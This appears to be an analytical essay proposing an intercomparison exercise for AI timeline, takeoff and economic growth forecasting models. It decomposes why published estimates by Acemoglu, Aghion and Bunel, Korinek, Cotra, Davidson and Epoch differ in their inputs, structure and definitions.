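# Designing an intercomparison exercise for AI timeline, takeoff and economic impact models

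## Why published AI forecasts cannot yet be compared

Researchers build quantitative models to estimate when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a given level of ability, how fast it will improve after that, and how it will affect the economy. Economists at universities and central banks publish such models, as do consultancies and small research groups that work only on AI. An intercomparison exercise is a joint project in which several teams run their own models on agreed scenarios and report agreed outputs. Climate scientists compare their models this way, but AI forecasters do not, so a reader who compares two AI forecasts usually cannot tell why they differ.

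Published forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth differ widely. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, collected fourteen estimates of what AI will add to yearly growth. They range from 0.07 percentage points, from the economist Daron Acemoglu, to 30, from *GATE* (2025), a model that Ege Erdil and colleagues built at the research organisation Epoch AI. Newer work has not narrowed the range. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), a commentary that AI Frontiers published in May 2026, gives a range of 0.1 to 30. In September, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), put AI's contribution by 2030 at under half a percentage point in the most modest of its three scenarios. The two higher scenarios are called "substantial" and "extreme".

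Dates vary just as widely. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND, a US policy research organisation, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report estimates of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. They give about 2030 for Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*; about 2033 for the forecasting site Metaculus in early 2026; and 2047 for the median answer in the latest large survey of AI researchers, from 2023. AGI here is roughly AI that does most economically valuable work as well as people do, though each source words its definition differently. One team's dates can also change by years within months. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the group behind *AI 2027*, puts the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model the same group published that spring.

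### What goes into the models and what comes out

A timeline model takes trends in computing power, spending and algorithmic efficiency and returns a date, or a probability distribution over dates, for some level of AI ability. A takeoff model takes assumptions about how much AI can replace human researchers and how much progress research yields, and returns the speed of progress after some starting point. An economic impact model takes the range of tasks AI can do, the resulting cost savings and the pace of adoption, and returns GDP, productivity, wages or employment.

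The best-known timeline model is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors, which forecasts when developers will have enough computing power to match some estimate of the computation behind human intelligence. Tom Davidson's 2023 model is the usual reference for takeoff. But many models cover more than one of timelines, takeoff and economic impact. The AI Futures Project's model forecasts both when milestones will be reached and how fast progress will be between them, and *GATE* links computing power and algorithms to automation and then to economic growth.

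That overlap makes it awkward to give every team the same inputs, because one model's input is another's output. Korinek and colleagues use a path of AI capability as an input, which timeline models produce as their output. Many models take investment in AI as an outside assumption, but *GATE* calculates it by having a hypothetical planner choose the spending that is best for households over their lifetimes. Cunningham reports that the model's figure for 2025 is about $25 trillion. According to the RAND review, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were together investing a little over $300 billion a year at the time. Making *GATE* follow actual spending would override one of its central parts and presumably produce much slower growth.

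### Three sources of difference

Two results can differ because the modellers fed in different numbers, because their equations differ, or because they forecast different things. The first two are easiest to see in symbols. Write a model's result as $f(x)$, where $x$ stands for everything the modellers feed in and $f$ for their equations. If teams A and B report the same quantity, the gap between their results splits in two:

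$$f_A(x_A) - f_B(x_B) = [f_A(x_A) - f_A(x_B)] + [f_A(x_B) - f_B(x_B)]$$

The difference between the forecasts of models A and B has two parts. The first is the effect of inputs, which is model A's forecast on its own inputs minus its forecast on B's inputs. The second is the structural difference, which remains when both models use B's inputs. Publications normally give only the total difference, so somebody has to run model A on B's inputs to separate the two parts.

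The split also depends on which inputs the two models share. If extra computing power changes A's result a lot and B's hardly at all, the structural difference will be small when computing grows slowly and large when it grows fast. One shared scenario is therefore not enough to show how far two models disagree.

Changing only a model's inputs can shift its forecast date by a decade. Sarma and colleagues note that updating compute-based models with newer trends in computing and algorithmic progress moved the central estimate from around 2040 to around 2030.

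A 2023 projection by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek, summarised by Cunningham, illustrates how the choice of equations can change a forecast. They start from official projections in which productivity grows by 33 percent over twenty years. They then suppose that AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive and that cognitive work is about 60 percent of the economy, which raises output by 18 percent. With no other effects, productivity after twenty years is about 57 percent above its starting point (1.33 times 1.18). When they keep the 18 percent gain but also assume that more productive workers speed up innovation, adding one percentage point of growth a year, output nearly doubles.

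The example also shows that equations and inputs are hard to separate. The new channel adds a parameter, the one point a year, whose value the authors assume. A model without the channel gives the same results as a model with the channel set to zero, so teams could reasonably disagree about whether the two models differ in structure or in a parameter value.

Forecasts cover different quantities more often than their headline figures suggest, which accounts for part of the range in growth estimates. Acemoglu's 0.07 refers to total factor productivity (TFP) in the United States, the part of output growth that more labour or capital does not explain. The 30 from *GATE* is the whole growth rate of gross world product. Against a recent average of about 3 percent, the addition from AI would be nearer 27 points. Cunningham also lists 18 for a paper by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, which is again a whole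 growth rate, in a scenario that assumes full automation within twenty years. Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points refer to labour productivity over the ten years after widespread adoption, whenever that occurs. Economists at the OECD produced two ranges in a single piece of work, 0.25 to 0.6 points for TFP and 0.4 to 0.9 for labour productivity. A reader who compared one of these ranges with a rival's figure for the other measure would see a disagreement that does not exist.

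Efforts to put the forecasts on one scale run into this problem. AI Frontiers charted them by applying each growth rate to US GDP, although one source models the whole world and another models productivity in 47 countries. The commentary also describes Acemoglu's and Korinek's estimates as 25-fold apart. That ratio seems to be 18 divided by 0.71, but the 18 percent is a yearly rate and Acemoglu's 0.71 percent is a ten-year total. On yearly figures the ratio is about 250, and it still compares GDP growth with TFP growth.

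Some published numbers may also not be forecasts. Erdil, *GATE*'s lead author, has written that he does not personally predict 30 percent average yearly growth in the United States over the next decade. He says that the model gives such growth under some reasonable parameter values, but that his own timelines are longer and that the model may be wrong. A range that includes both *GATE*'s default run and Acemoglu's considered estimate mixes a conditional result with a belief.

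Forecasts often cannot be compared on outcomes other than growth because too few sources cover them. Cunningham's table has columns for the labour share, employment, computing and consumer surplus. Four of his fourteen sources have no entry in any of these columns, and only Acemoglu has one under consumer surplus.

Forecast dates have the same problem. The survey of AI researchers that gave a median of 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" gave 2116 for the "full automation of labor", so a change of wording moved the median by 69 years. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, when firms build it into products and workflows, and when it shows up in productivity or labour markets. Computer scientists mostly forecast the first and economists the last, so "AGI by 2030" and "no major labor impact until 2045" could both be true. Takeoff also has no common definition.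 The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures it as the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses economic growth, and calls a takeoff slow if output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

Better definitions would not remove every gap between forecasts, though. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. An intercomparison exercise could isolate this remaining disagreement.

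### What an intercomparison exercise is

*Introducing AIMIP* (Henn, 2026) describes a model intercomparison project in climate science as a standardised experiment that every model must run and for which every team supplies the same outputs. Climate scientists use the long-running Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) to compare forecasts of the effects of greenhouse gas emissions in this way.

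Henn, who works at the research institute Ai2, was announcing a newer project, the AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP). It compares AI models of the climate, which are programs that learn to simulate the atmosphere from weather records. Despite its name, AIMIP has nothing to do with forecasts of AI, but it contains most of the parts that an exercise for AI forecasts would need, and it is small enough to describe in full.

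Six groups submitted eight simulations to its first phase. Each team trained its model only on observations from 1979 to 2014 and then simulated 1979 to 2024, so the last ten years tested it on data not used in training. Forecasters call such a test on known events a hindcast. The organisers prescribed the ocean and sea ice from historical records so that any differences would come from the atmosphere alone. Numbers or time series that every model must use, like these, are called harmonized inputs. Each team chose its own model architecture. All of them reported temperature, humidity and wind at seven levels of the atmosphere, along with surface temperature and rainfall. These were the common output metrics, which the organisers define once and every team reports.

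The AI models did very well on average historical conditions and typically beat a conventional physics-based model. Some also matched the observed warming trend closely, but others fell well short of it, especially in the ten years outside their training data. The teams also simulated a sudden warming of the entire ocean surface by 2 or 4 degrees Celsius. Those results diverged widely, and some looked physically implausible. A model's success on the familiar period was a poor guide to its behavior outside it, which matters for AI forecasting because every milestone of interest lies outside the historical record.

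Averaging forecasts does not show why they differ. In a January 2023 literature review, Epoch AI asked its own staff how much they trusted each of five timeline models and weighted the models accordingly. The individual medians ranged from 2052 to beyond the year 3000, and the weighted average had a median of 2089. Five judgement-based forecasts, combined with a different averaging formula, gave 2045. The reviewers warned that the forecasts did not all define the target alike and that the averages were sensitive to the weights and even more sensitive to the aggregation method. They also wrote that they could not tell why the judgement-based dates were earlier. The forecasters might have rejected the models' methods, or accepted the methods but used different inputs. Rerunning the models on common inputs would provide evidence on this question.

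Surveys of experts come a little closer to being comparable. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of economists, staff of AI companies, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected US growth of 2.5 percent a year, against the 2.0 percent typical of medium-run forecasts by government agencies and private forecasters. The researchers also asked for forecasts assuming rapid AI progress, so respondents shared a scenario, as modelling teams would in an intercomparison. But respondents do not provide equations that somebody else can rerun with one number changed. When two groups disagree under the same scenario, researchers have to rely on the groups' own explanations for the reason.

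### Outside checks on the existing models

The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues is the fullest account of how little independent checking AI forecasting models have received. It describes compute-based forecasting of AGI as a young field with few independent models and few modellers. Single teams or individuals typically produce the influential models. Outsiders have not systematically tried to reproduce the results, look for coding errors or test how the output changes under other assumptions, though these checks are routine in other sciences that make high-stakes predictions. The review names Cotra's and Davidson's models as lacking systematic replication.

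The word "systematically" matters in that finding, because outsiders have criticised individual models in detail. The review cites Jennifer Lin's 2022 critique of Biological Anchors, which objected that uncertainty about how much of the brain's activity matters for intelligence may outweigh the rest of the calculation, so that people with different starting beliefs are not persuaded to change them. But critiques like this examine one model's assumptions without running it against its rivals.

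The review's claim of absence is open to question because large language models wrote most of the text, under human direction and checking, and because the review states that it is not a systematic survey of the literature. The acknowledgements lend the claim some support, as they thank both Cotra and Kokotajlo for feedback. Cotra would very likely have known of a serious replication of her own model.

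Sarma and colleagues recommend that funders and research bodies institutionalise independent validation of the influential models, with scrutiny comparable to what climate modelling and macroeconomic projection receive. Institutions independent of the organisations whose futures are being predicted would adversarially test the core assumptions, run open sensitivity analyses, and compare predictions with outcomes as evidence comes in. Their research agenda also calls for replications of Biological Anchors and similar models, new models with different structural assumptions, and a comparative record of the parameter choices in the leading frameworks, so that researchers can see where different assumptions lead to different predictions.

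That last item is the nearest thing to a proposal for an intercomparison exercise. It would show where the inputs differ, but it would not require any team to run its model on another's numbers, so the size of the structural differences would stay unknown. Two web searches and one search of preprints on 4 December 2026 found no joint exercise for AI timeline, takeoff or economic impact models, either under way or formally proposed. The searches did not cover the news and would have missed plans that teams have discussed only in private.

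## Three economic estimates from one formula

The lowest growth estimate in the range, 0.07 percentage points a year, comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, in which Acemoglu (2025) multiplied four numbers to estimate how much AI will raise TFP in the United States over ten years. The paper had circulated as a draft since 2024, and in June of that year Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the same formula with their own reading of the evidence and got 0.68 points a year, about ten times as much.

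The MIT Stone Center, a research centre on inequality and the future of work that Acemoglu helps to direct, put the two calculations side by side on a web page, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*. The page now also includes the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, whose working paper comes from an institute set up by the AI company Anthropic. The first two papers use the same equation, so the gap between their estimates comes entirely from their inputs. This makes them about the easiest pair of AI forecasts to compare, while the third paper was harder to fit into the comparison.

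### The formula and the theorem behind it

In symbols, with the gain counted over ten years:

$$\text{TFP gain} = \text{exposed share} \times \text{profitable share} \times \text{cost saving} \times \text{labour share}$$

The exposed share is the part of GDP that comes from tasks AI could do or speed up. The profitable share is the fraction of those tasks where AI would be worth its cost to firms. The cost saving is the average fall in labour costs on the tasks where firms use AI. The last factor is the share of value added that goes to workers in exposed tasks. It scales down the saving because firms also pay for capital, which AI does not make cheaper in this formula.

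The formula rests on Hulten's theorem, a 1978 result in growth accounting. According to the theorem, when an activity becomes slightly cheaper, aggregate productivity rises by the percentage saving times the activity's share of spending in the economy. If AI cuts the cost of a task by 10 percent and that task accounts for 2 percent of GDP, the whole economy becomes 0.2 percent more productive. For a small change, the result doesn't depend on how firms rearrange work around the cheaper task, because in an efficient economy labour and capital already earn as much in one use as in another, so moving a little of either adds almost nothing.

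AI's effect may not be small, however. Korinek and colleagues solved their model both exactly and with the formula, which gives some idea of the formula's error. In their middle scenario, the formula puts the rise in TFP at 0.032 (in logarithms, so about 3 percent), and the exact solution is 0.029. The exact figure is lower because tasks in their model are poor substitutes for one another, so spending on a task falls as AI makes it cheaper, and further savings on it add less to TFP. In their extreme scenario, the formula gives 0.144, while their published result is about 0.126, even though it includes a small extra gain from faster research.

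Acemoglu's inputs give 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, or 0.66 percent over ten years. Aghion and Bunel's inputs give 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068, or 6.8 percent. The product of the first two factors is the share of GDP that AI affects, which is 4.6 percent for Acemoglu and 30 percent for Aghion and Bunel.

### Where the tenfold gap comes from

The larger result is 10.3 times the smaller. Because the formula is a pure product, that ratio is the product of four ratios, one for each factor, and logarithms turn the product into a sum:

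$$\ln 10.3 = \ln 3.0 + \ln 2.17 + \ln 1.48 + \ln 1.07$$

$$2.33 \approx 1.10 + 0.78 + 0.39 + 0.06$$

Dividing each term by the total gives its share of the gap. Exposure accounts for about 47 percent, the profitable share for 33, the cost saving for 17 and the labour share for 3.

In percentage points, a factor's contribution depends on the order in which the factors are changed. Raising exposure from 20 to 60 percent adds 1.3 points to Acemoglu's ten-year total if nothing else changes, but 4.6 points if the other three factors are already set to Aghion and Bunel's values. In logarithms the order makes no difference. The logarithmic split works only when the estimate is a product of factors, so it would not work for a model such as *GATE*, in which growth feeds back into investment.

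The exposure figures differ because they come from different studies. Acemoglu takes his 20 percent from Eloundou and colleagues, who count a job as exposed if a language model could significantly cut the time that certain tasks take. They put exposed tasks at 19.9 percent of GDP. Aghion and Bunel take their 60 percent from Pizzinelli and colleagues, who start from the abilities that work requires instead of from tasks. The 60 percent is a share of tasks, not of GDP, but Aghion and Bunel assume that the two are close, provided exposed tasks do not cluster in a few sectors.

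Aghion and Bunel cite a third study, by Gmyrek and colleagues, which rates tasks one at a time and finds 18.5 percent exposed in advanced countries. Both task-by-task studies therefore put exposure at roughly a fifth, and nearly half of the tenfold gap depends on preferring the ability-based measure. Aghion and Bunel give no argument for that preference. They treat the studies as a range from 18.5 to 68 percent (the top figure is for the United Kingdom) and set their baseline near the upper end.

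Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's both base the profitable share on work by Svanberg and colleagues, who compared the cost of computer vision, AI that interprets images, with the cost of the labour it would replace. They found that, at current costs, AI would be profitable for US firms in 23 percent of the vision tasks they studied. Acemoglu uses 23 percent for the whole decade. Aghion and Bunel object that this amounts to assuming AI will get no cheaper in ten years. Svanberg and colleagues also projected the share with costs falling by 10, 20 or 50 percent a year, and the fastest decline raises it to about 80 percent. Aghion and Bunel chose 22 percent a year, an estimate of how fast computing has been getting cheaper, which raises the share to about 50 percent. This assumes the whole cost of an AI system falls as fast as the cost of its computing. Still, some decline seems much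 more plausible than none, and this part of the gap between the estimates comes from a fairly ordinary dispute about whether to assume past cost declines will continue.

The cost savings estimates come from a handful of experiments. According to Aghion and Bunel, Acemoglu averaged a 40 percent gain for analysts and a 14 percent gain for customer service workers to get 27 percent. He left out a 55.8 percent gain for programmers because the task was too narrow. Aghion and Bunel include the programmers and appear to count customer service at 25 percent, the level the gain reached after a few months, which raises the average to about 40 percent.

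Neither team measured the savings on the tasks that firms would automate. The profitable share comes from image recognition, and the savings come from programming, writing and answering customers. Multiplying the two averages is right only if profitability and savings are unrelated across tasks. If firms adopt AI first where it saves most, this biases both estimates downward.

The different values given for the labour share probably don't reflect a disagreement. Aghion and Bunel write that they kept Acemoglu's value of 0.57, but the MIT Stone Center lists his value as 0.535. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a blog post on the April 2024 draft, reports a ten-year gain of 0.71 percent, which is what the formula gives with 0.57. Acemoglu seems to have revised the number after Aghion and Bunel copied it. Organisers who collect inputs from published papers would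 need to record which version of a paper each one came from.

Another pair of estimates built on the same theory differs even more. *AI Economics* (2026), a post on a personal website, compares Acemoglu's estimate with one of 0.7 to 1.8 points a year from Anthropic's Economic Index, which uses records of how people use the company's chatbot, Claude. The post finds a roughly sixteenfold gap, which it attributes to a disagreement about what AI does in actual use.

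### Fitting in a third team

Korinek and colleagues also multiply four numbers in the simplified version of their model, and the results look comparable.

| Factor | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek and colleagues (modest / substantial / extreme) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share | 20% | 60% | 20 / 30 / 50%, "affected mass of tasks" |
| Profitable share | 23% | 50% | 20 / 40 / 60%, "diffusion share of instances" |
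| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 0.30 / 0.45 / 0.80, fall in the logarithm of unit cost |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% |
| Total TFP gain | 0.66% in ten years | 6.8% in ten years | 0.7 / 3.1 / 13.4% in six years |
| Points per year | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.12 / 0.51 / 2.10 |

The last column labels the quantities because they differ, and the MIT Stone Center added a note on harmonizing to explain them. Acemoglu's 20 percent is a share of GDP, while the 20 percent in the modest scenario is a share of the economy's labour tasks, weighted by wages. The labour share is therefore used differently in each formula. Acemoglu uses it to convert a saving on labour into a saving on total cost, so he adjusts it to fit the exposed tasks. Korinek and colleagues use it to convert a share of wages into a share of GDP, so they take the figure for the whole economy.

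Exposure is also a judgement of what AI could do, whereas the affected mass starts from how people already use it. Korinek and colleagues start it at 14 percent in mid-2026, based on the share of each occupation's working time spent on tasks for which people already use Claude substantially. For 2030 they assume 20, 30 or 50 percent, spanning the low to high ends of Eloundou and colleagues' ratings of what is feasible.

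The second factor, the diffusion share, differs in a similar way. A task can be profitable to automate long before firms automate it, and the diffusion share counts only the times someone uses AI for the task. Korinek and colleagues set it at 10 percent for mid-2026. US Census Bureau surveys had found 18 percent of firms using AI in late 2025, but those firms used it for few of their tasks.

The units in the third row are easy to confuse. A fall of 0.30 in the logarithm of unit cost is a 26 percent cut in cost, or a 35 percent rise in productivity. The modest scenario's cost saving is slightly smaller than Acemoglu's 27 percent, but a reader who mistakenly compared the 35 percent with his figure would think the scenario's saving was clearly larger.

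The estimates also cover different time spans. Korinek and colleagues publish only total gains from 2024 to the start of 2030, so the Center computed their annual rates as $\ln(1+g)/6$, where $g$ is the total gain. The annual rates for the other two teams are their totals divided by ten. The modest scenario and Acemoglu's estimate have almost the same total gain, but the modest scenario's annual rate is nearly twice as high. Korinek and colleagues describe the scenario's effect on GDP, 1.6 percent by 2030, as only slightly above Acemoglu's estimate. His GDP estimate, which TerraDaily gives as 1.1 to 1.6 percent, covers ten years.

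An annual average also doesn't show when the growth happens. In the extreme scenario, TFP grows by 7.3 percent in the last year, compared with 1 percent without AI. AI therefore adds 6.3 percentage points that year, about three times its annual average of 2.10.

The Center also annualised the formula's direct results, but it seems to have taken the logarithm twice. For the extreme scenario, it reports 2.25 points a year. Korinek and colleagues already define the direct result, 0.144, as a change in logarithms, so dividing it by six gives 2.40.

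Extending the logarithmic split to the third team would assign 26 percent of the gap between Acemoglu and the substantial scenario to exposure, 35 percent to adoption, 32 percent to cost saving and 7 percent to the labour share. But the 35 percent would mix a disagreement about adoption with the difference between profitable and actual adoption, and the total gap would compare a six-year estimate with a ten-year one. Definitions and time spans must match for the estimates to be comparable, so before asking teams for values, organisers would need to settle what each input is a share of, whether it measures possible or actual use, its unit and its dates.

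Apollo Academy's *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (2026), a table for investors, skips that step. It puts Acemoglu's ten-year average in the same column as peak rates from other forecasts. One of the peaks is from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group that builds on Acemoglu's framework. In the group's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), AI's contribution reaches 0.2 points only in 2032 and fades once adoption is complete. The table also lists Aghion and Bunel at 0.2 to 0.4 points, although their central estimate is 0.68 and their full range is 0.07 to 1.24.

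### Effects outside the formula

Even if the three teams aligned every definition, their estimates would still omit the same effects. The formula adds up savings on tasks that people already perform, each weighted by its present share of spending. A product that nobody makes yet has no share, so the formula leaves it out. *contra acemoglu on ai*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues more broadly that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's macroeconomic effects but leaves out the most important ones. The teams could not answer this objection by exchanging inputs, because the missing effects stay at zero whatever values the teams choose.

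The economists discuss faster research more than any other omission. Aghion and Bunel say that their estimate may be a lower bound because AI could also automate the production of ideas, which would raise growth permanently. They add that the size and timing of this effect are hard to judge, since somebody still has to test the millions of new materials an AI system might propose. They also note that their estimate omits weak competition among the few large firms that control the data and computing power AI needs, which could hold growth back.

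In the same paper, Aghion and Bunel also make an estimate without the formula, supposing that AI will raise productivity growth as much as earlier technologies did. Growth rose from 1.8 to 3.1 percent a year in Europe with electricity in the 1920s, and from 1.4 to 2.2 percent in the United States with information technology after 1995, which suggests that AI would add 0.8 to 1.3 points. These increases include the effects of new products and inventions that came with the technologies, which may be why they exceed 0.68. But they are measured in labour productivity, which also rises when firms give each worker more equipment, so some of the difference may again come from definitions.

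Korinek and colleagues do include research in their full model, but its effect by 2030 is small. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas ends up only 0.6 percent above its path without AI. Research budgets grow with GDP, but ideas get harder to find and the gains take decades to build up. Korinek and colleagues consider this estimate a likely lower bound because they fix AI progress in advance for each scenario, so faster research cannot produce better AI sooner. That feedback drives the fastest takeoff forecasts.

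## Compute-based models run on other people's inputs

The models that include this feedback add it to a simpler compute-based model, which dates advanced AI by estimating when developers will be able to afford enough computation to train it. The result depends on only a few inputs, so an outsider can replace them. In 2023 Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, replaced some of the modellers' inputs in two such models with tournament participants' predictions. This is probably the closest timeline models have come to an intercomparison.

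### From computing power to a date

Modellers count computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. They estimate the amount $T$ that would be enough to train advanced AI with the algorithms of some base year, and then look for the first year $t$ in which

$$A_t \times F_t \times S_t > T$$

Here $S_t$ is the money spent on the largest training run, $F_t$ is the number of FLOP a dollar buys, and $A_t$ is the factor by which algorithms have become more efficient since the base year. The left side, effective compute, is the product of these three, so their growth rates add when expressed in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). If the largest run so far used $10^{26}$ effective FLOP and $T$ is $10^{36}$, ten orders of magnitude remain. Covering them takes twenty years at half an order of magnitude a year, or ten years at one order a year.

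Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report estimates $T$ from biology, using six anchors that include the computation a person's brain performs while growing up and the computation evolution needed to produce brains. Astral Codex Ten's blog post on the report, *Biological Anchors*, works through one estimate. It starts from a model with about $10^{15}$ parameters, some 10,000 times as many as GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020. Training it would take $10^{30}$ FLOP multiplied by a factor for the "horizon", which is roughly how long the model must wait to learn whether an action worked. Nobody knows the right horizon, and Davidson's 2023 takeoff report for Open Philanthropy, where Cotra also worked, puts about five orders of magnitude between a horizon of ten seconds and one of a month. Cotra therefore used a very wide probability distribution for $T$, centred near $10^{36}$.

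The result was a 46 percent chance that developers could afford the computation for transformative AI by 2050. Transformative AI means AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra's own median date was 2050, but in 2022 she moved it to 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, judges the report's premises impressively correct but its conclusion twenty years too late. The weakest input seems to have been algorithmic progress, on which Cotra wrote that she had spent very little time. She assumed that the computation needed for a given result would halve every 2 to 3.5 years, while a later Epoch AI estimate from historical data was 0.75 years. Over a decade, halving every three years makes algorithms about 10 times as efficient, while halving every nine months makes them about 10,000 times as efficient. A reader commented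 on Astral Codex Ten that if Cotra had got this input right, social pressure might have led her to adjust others until the answer sounded reasonable again.

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, released in May 2023, makes the same comparison but derives $T$ from language models. It starts from a scaling law, a formula for how a model's prediction errors shrink as developers add parameters and data. As errors fall, a judge needs to read more of the model's text to tell it from a human expert's. Epoch estimates how much training a model would need for its text to pass as human over roughly the length of a scientific paper. It assumes that human judges need about 53 times as much text as an ideal judge would, a number that comes from a poll of its own staff and that it calls perhaps the most subjective in the model. Epoch then draws every input at random from a range, repeats the calculation many times,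 and counts the share of runs in which effective compute has passed $T$ by each year.

Epoch has since changed the inputs a great deal. In October 2023 it raised the assumed growth in spending on the largest training run from 34–91 percent a year to 146–246 percent, after deciding to follow the trend for all significant training runs instead of only the largest. The median date was 2036 when Hadshar used the model and is now 2029. Faster spending growth presumably explains most of the shift, though Epoch revised other parts too. The technical appendix on the same page still describes the old spending range, so a team that rebuilt the model from it would get later dates than Epoch reports.

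### What Davidson's model and GATE add

Cotra's model and the Direct Approach take the growth of spending, hardware and algorithms as given. Davidson's model calculates much of this growth. He assumes that AI can do all cognitive tasks after a training run of $10^{36}$ effective FLOP, and 20 percent of them, weighted by economic value, after one of $10^{32}$. He calls the difference of four orders of magnitude the "effective FLOP gap" and considers gaps of one to eight orders of magnitude plausible. Takeoff is the time it takes to cross the gap.

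During the crossing, AI does a growing share of the work of improving chips and algorithms, which speeds up the crossing itself. If AI takes over a share $x$ of tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, so output rises by at least $1/(1-x)$. How much further it can rise depends on how badly the remaining human tasks hold everything up:

$$\frac{1}{1-x} \;\le\; \text{gain} \;\le\; \left(\frac{1}{1-x}\right)^{1-1/\rho}$$

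The parameter $\rho$ measures how easily one task can stand in for another, and it is negative when tasks are poor substitutes. Davidson's best guess is $-0.5$, so automating half the tasks multiplies output by between 2 and 8. With *GATE*'s default of $-0.65$, the upper limit would be a little under 6.

Investment also jumps at a point that Davidson calls "wake up", when AI can automate about 6 percent of tasks and companies and governments notice its potential. The best-guess takeoff lasts about twelve years with human investment alone and about five with automation included. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the web version of the model. Epoch wrote the code for this version and ran 10,000 simulations with varied parameters, in which the median takeoff was about three years.

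Davidson's comparison with Biological Anchors comes close to measuring the effect of model structure. Both models used nearly the same distribution for $T$, but his median year for full automation of cognitive work was 2043, compared with 2053 in Biological Anchors. He attributes about six years of the difference to AI speeding up progress before it can do everything, and about two to faster growth in spending. But he had changed the spending assumptions, so the equations don't account for the full ten years.

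In *GATE*, a planner sets investment and divides computation between training AI and running it. Expanding chip production costs more the faster it happens, and chips wear out at 30 percent a year. Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed the paper for Epoch AI, thought it handled the step from AI revenue to new chip factories better than earlier models. According to Epoch's announcement of the model, the planner may spend more than 10 percent of world GDP on computing, about fifty times the level at the time. Epoch's researchers could add obstacles to reduce this spending, but they acknowledge that doing so raises the question of whether they are forcing the result they want.

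Despite their new structure, Davidson's model and *GATE* both set the training requirement by the method of Biological Anchors, as the AI Futures Project points out. *GATE*'s default is $10^{36.5}$, which its documentation takes from Cotra. Three of the four models thus depend on Cotra's estimate for the input that matters most. *GATE* also seems to have borrowed the number without converting it. Cotra's $T$ assumes 2020 algorithms, while *GATE* measures effective compute relative to 2025. By the paper's own figures, the compute needed for a given result halves every 9 to 16 months, so five years of progress would lower the requirement by a factor of roughly 13 to 100.

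### Tournament forecasts as inputs

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected predictions from 80 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, and 89 experts on catastrophic risks. They worked in teams, exchanged written arguments and stopped updating their predictions on 31 October 2022. Three of the questions concerned quantities that these models use, though nobody had written the questions with the models in mind. Around 31 superforecasters answered each one.

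In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar (2023) matched the XPT forecasts to inputs in Cotra's model. Forecasts of spending on the largest AI experiment supplied the cost of the largest training run and its growth. Forecasts of the lowest price of computing supplied FLOP per dollar. Forecasts of how much less computation researchers would need to train an image classifier stood in for algorithmic progress. No question covered $T$, so Hadshar kept Cotra's distribution for it.

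| Input | Cotra | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Time for that cost to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| FLOP per dollar | $3.8 \times 10^{18}$ (2025) | $7 \times 10^{17}$ (2024) |
| Time for the price of computing to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Time for algorithms to halve the computation needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

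Spending made the largest difference to the output. Over 25 years, spending grows about 1,000-fold if it doubles every 2.5 years, but about 8-fold if it doubles every 8.4 years. Many forecasters had started from current costs and applied a modest multiplier. Some argued that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for years, or that a shortage of data would keep language models small. Cotra had worked backwards from what companies would pay for a transformative system.

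Some other differences come from how the questions were worded. The price question was about a chip's retail price at launch, while Cotra allowed for the two- to threefold discounts that large companies get, which explains most of the difference in FLOP per dollar. The image question covered one narrow task, where progress is probably easier than in AI in general. When Hadshar slowed the forecasters' rate of progress to allow for this, the output barely changed.

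The second exercise used the Direct Approach, and Hadshar could match even less of it to the forecasts. The questions on spending and image classification fitted the model's inputs, but the one on computing prices did not, because the model takes only the extra performance that specialised chips will add each year as an input. Hadshar therefore kept Epoch's hardware projection, along with its estimate of $T$. Superforecasters expected spending to grow by 6.4 to 11 percent a year and experts by 5.7 to 19.5 percent, while Epoch's range at the time was 34 to 91 percent. The forecasters' ranges for spending and algorithmic progress did not overlap with Epoch's.

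| Chance of transformative AI | Cotra's model, her inputs | Cotra's model, superforecasters' inputs | Direct Approach, Epoch's inputs | Direct Approach, superforecasters' inputs | Direct Approach, experts' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2050 | 46% | 20% | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| By 2070 | – | 35% | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| By 2100 | 78% | 60% | 80% | 66% | 74% |
| Median year | 2050 | about 2090 | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |

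The superforecasters' inputs moved the dates by 16 to 40 years. They also widened the gap between the two models' median years, from 14 years with their makers' inputs to about 25. When growth is slow, any remaining difference in the distance to $T$ takes longer to cover. Yet the gap between the models' chances by 2050 narrowed from 24 percentage points to 18. Harmonizing the inputs would therefore appear to increase the disagreement in an intercomparison that reported only median years, and to reduce it in one that reported only the chances by 2050.

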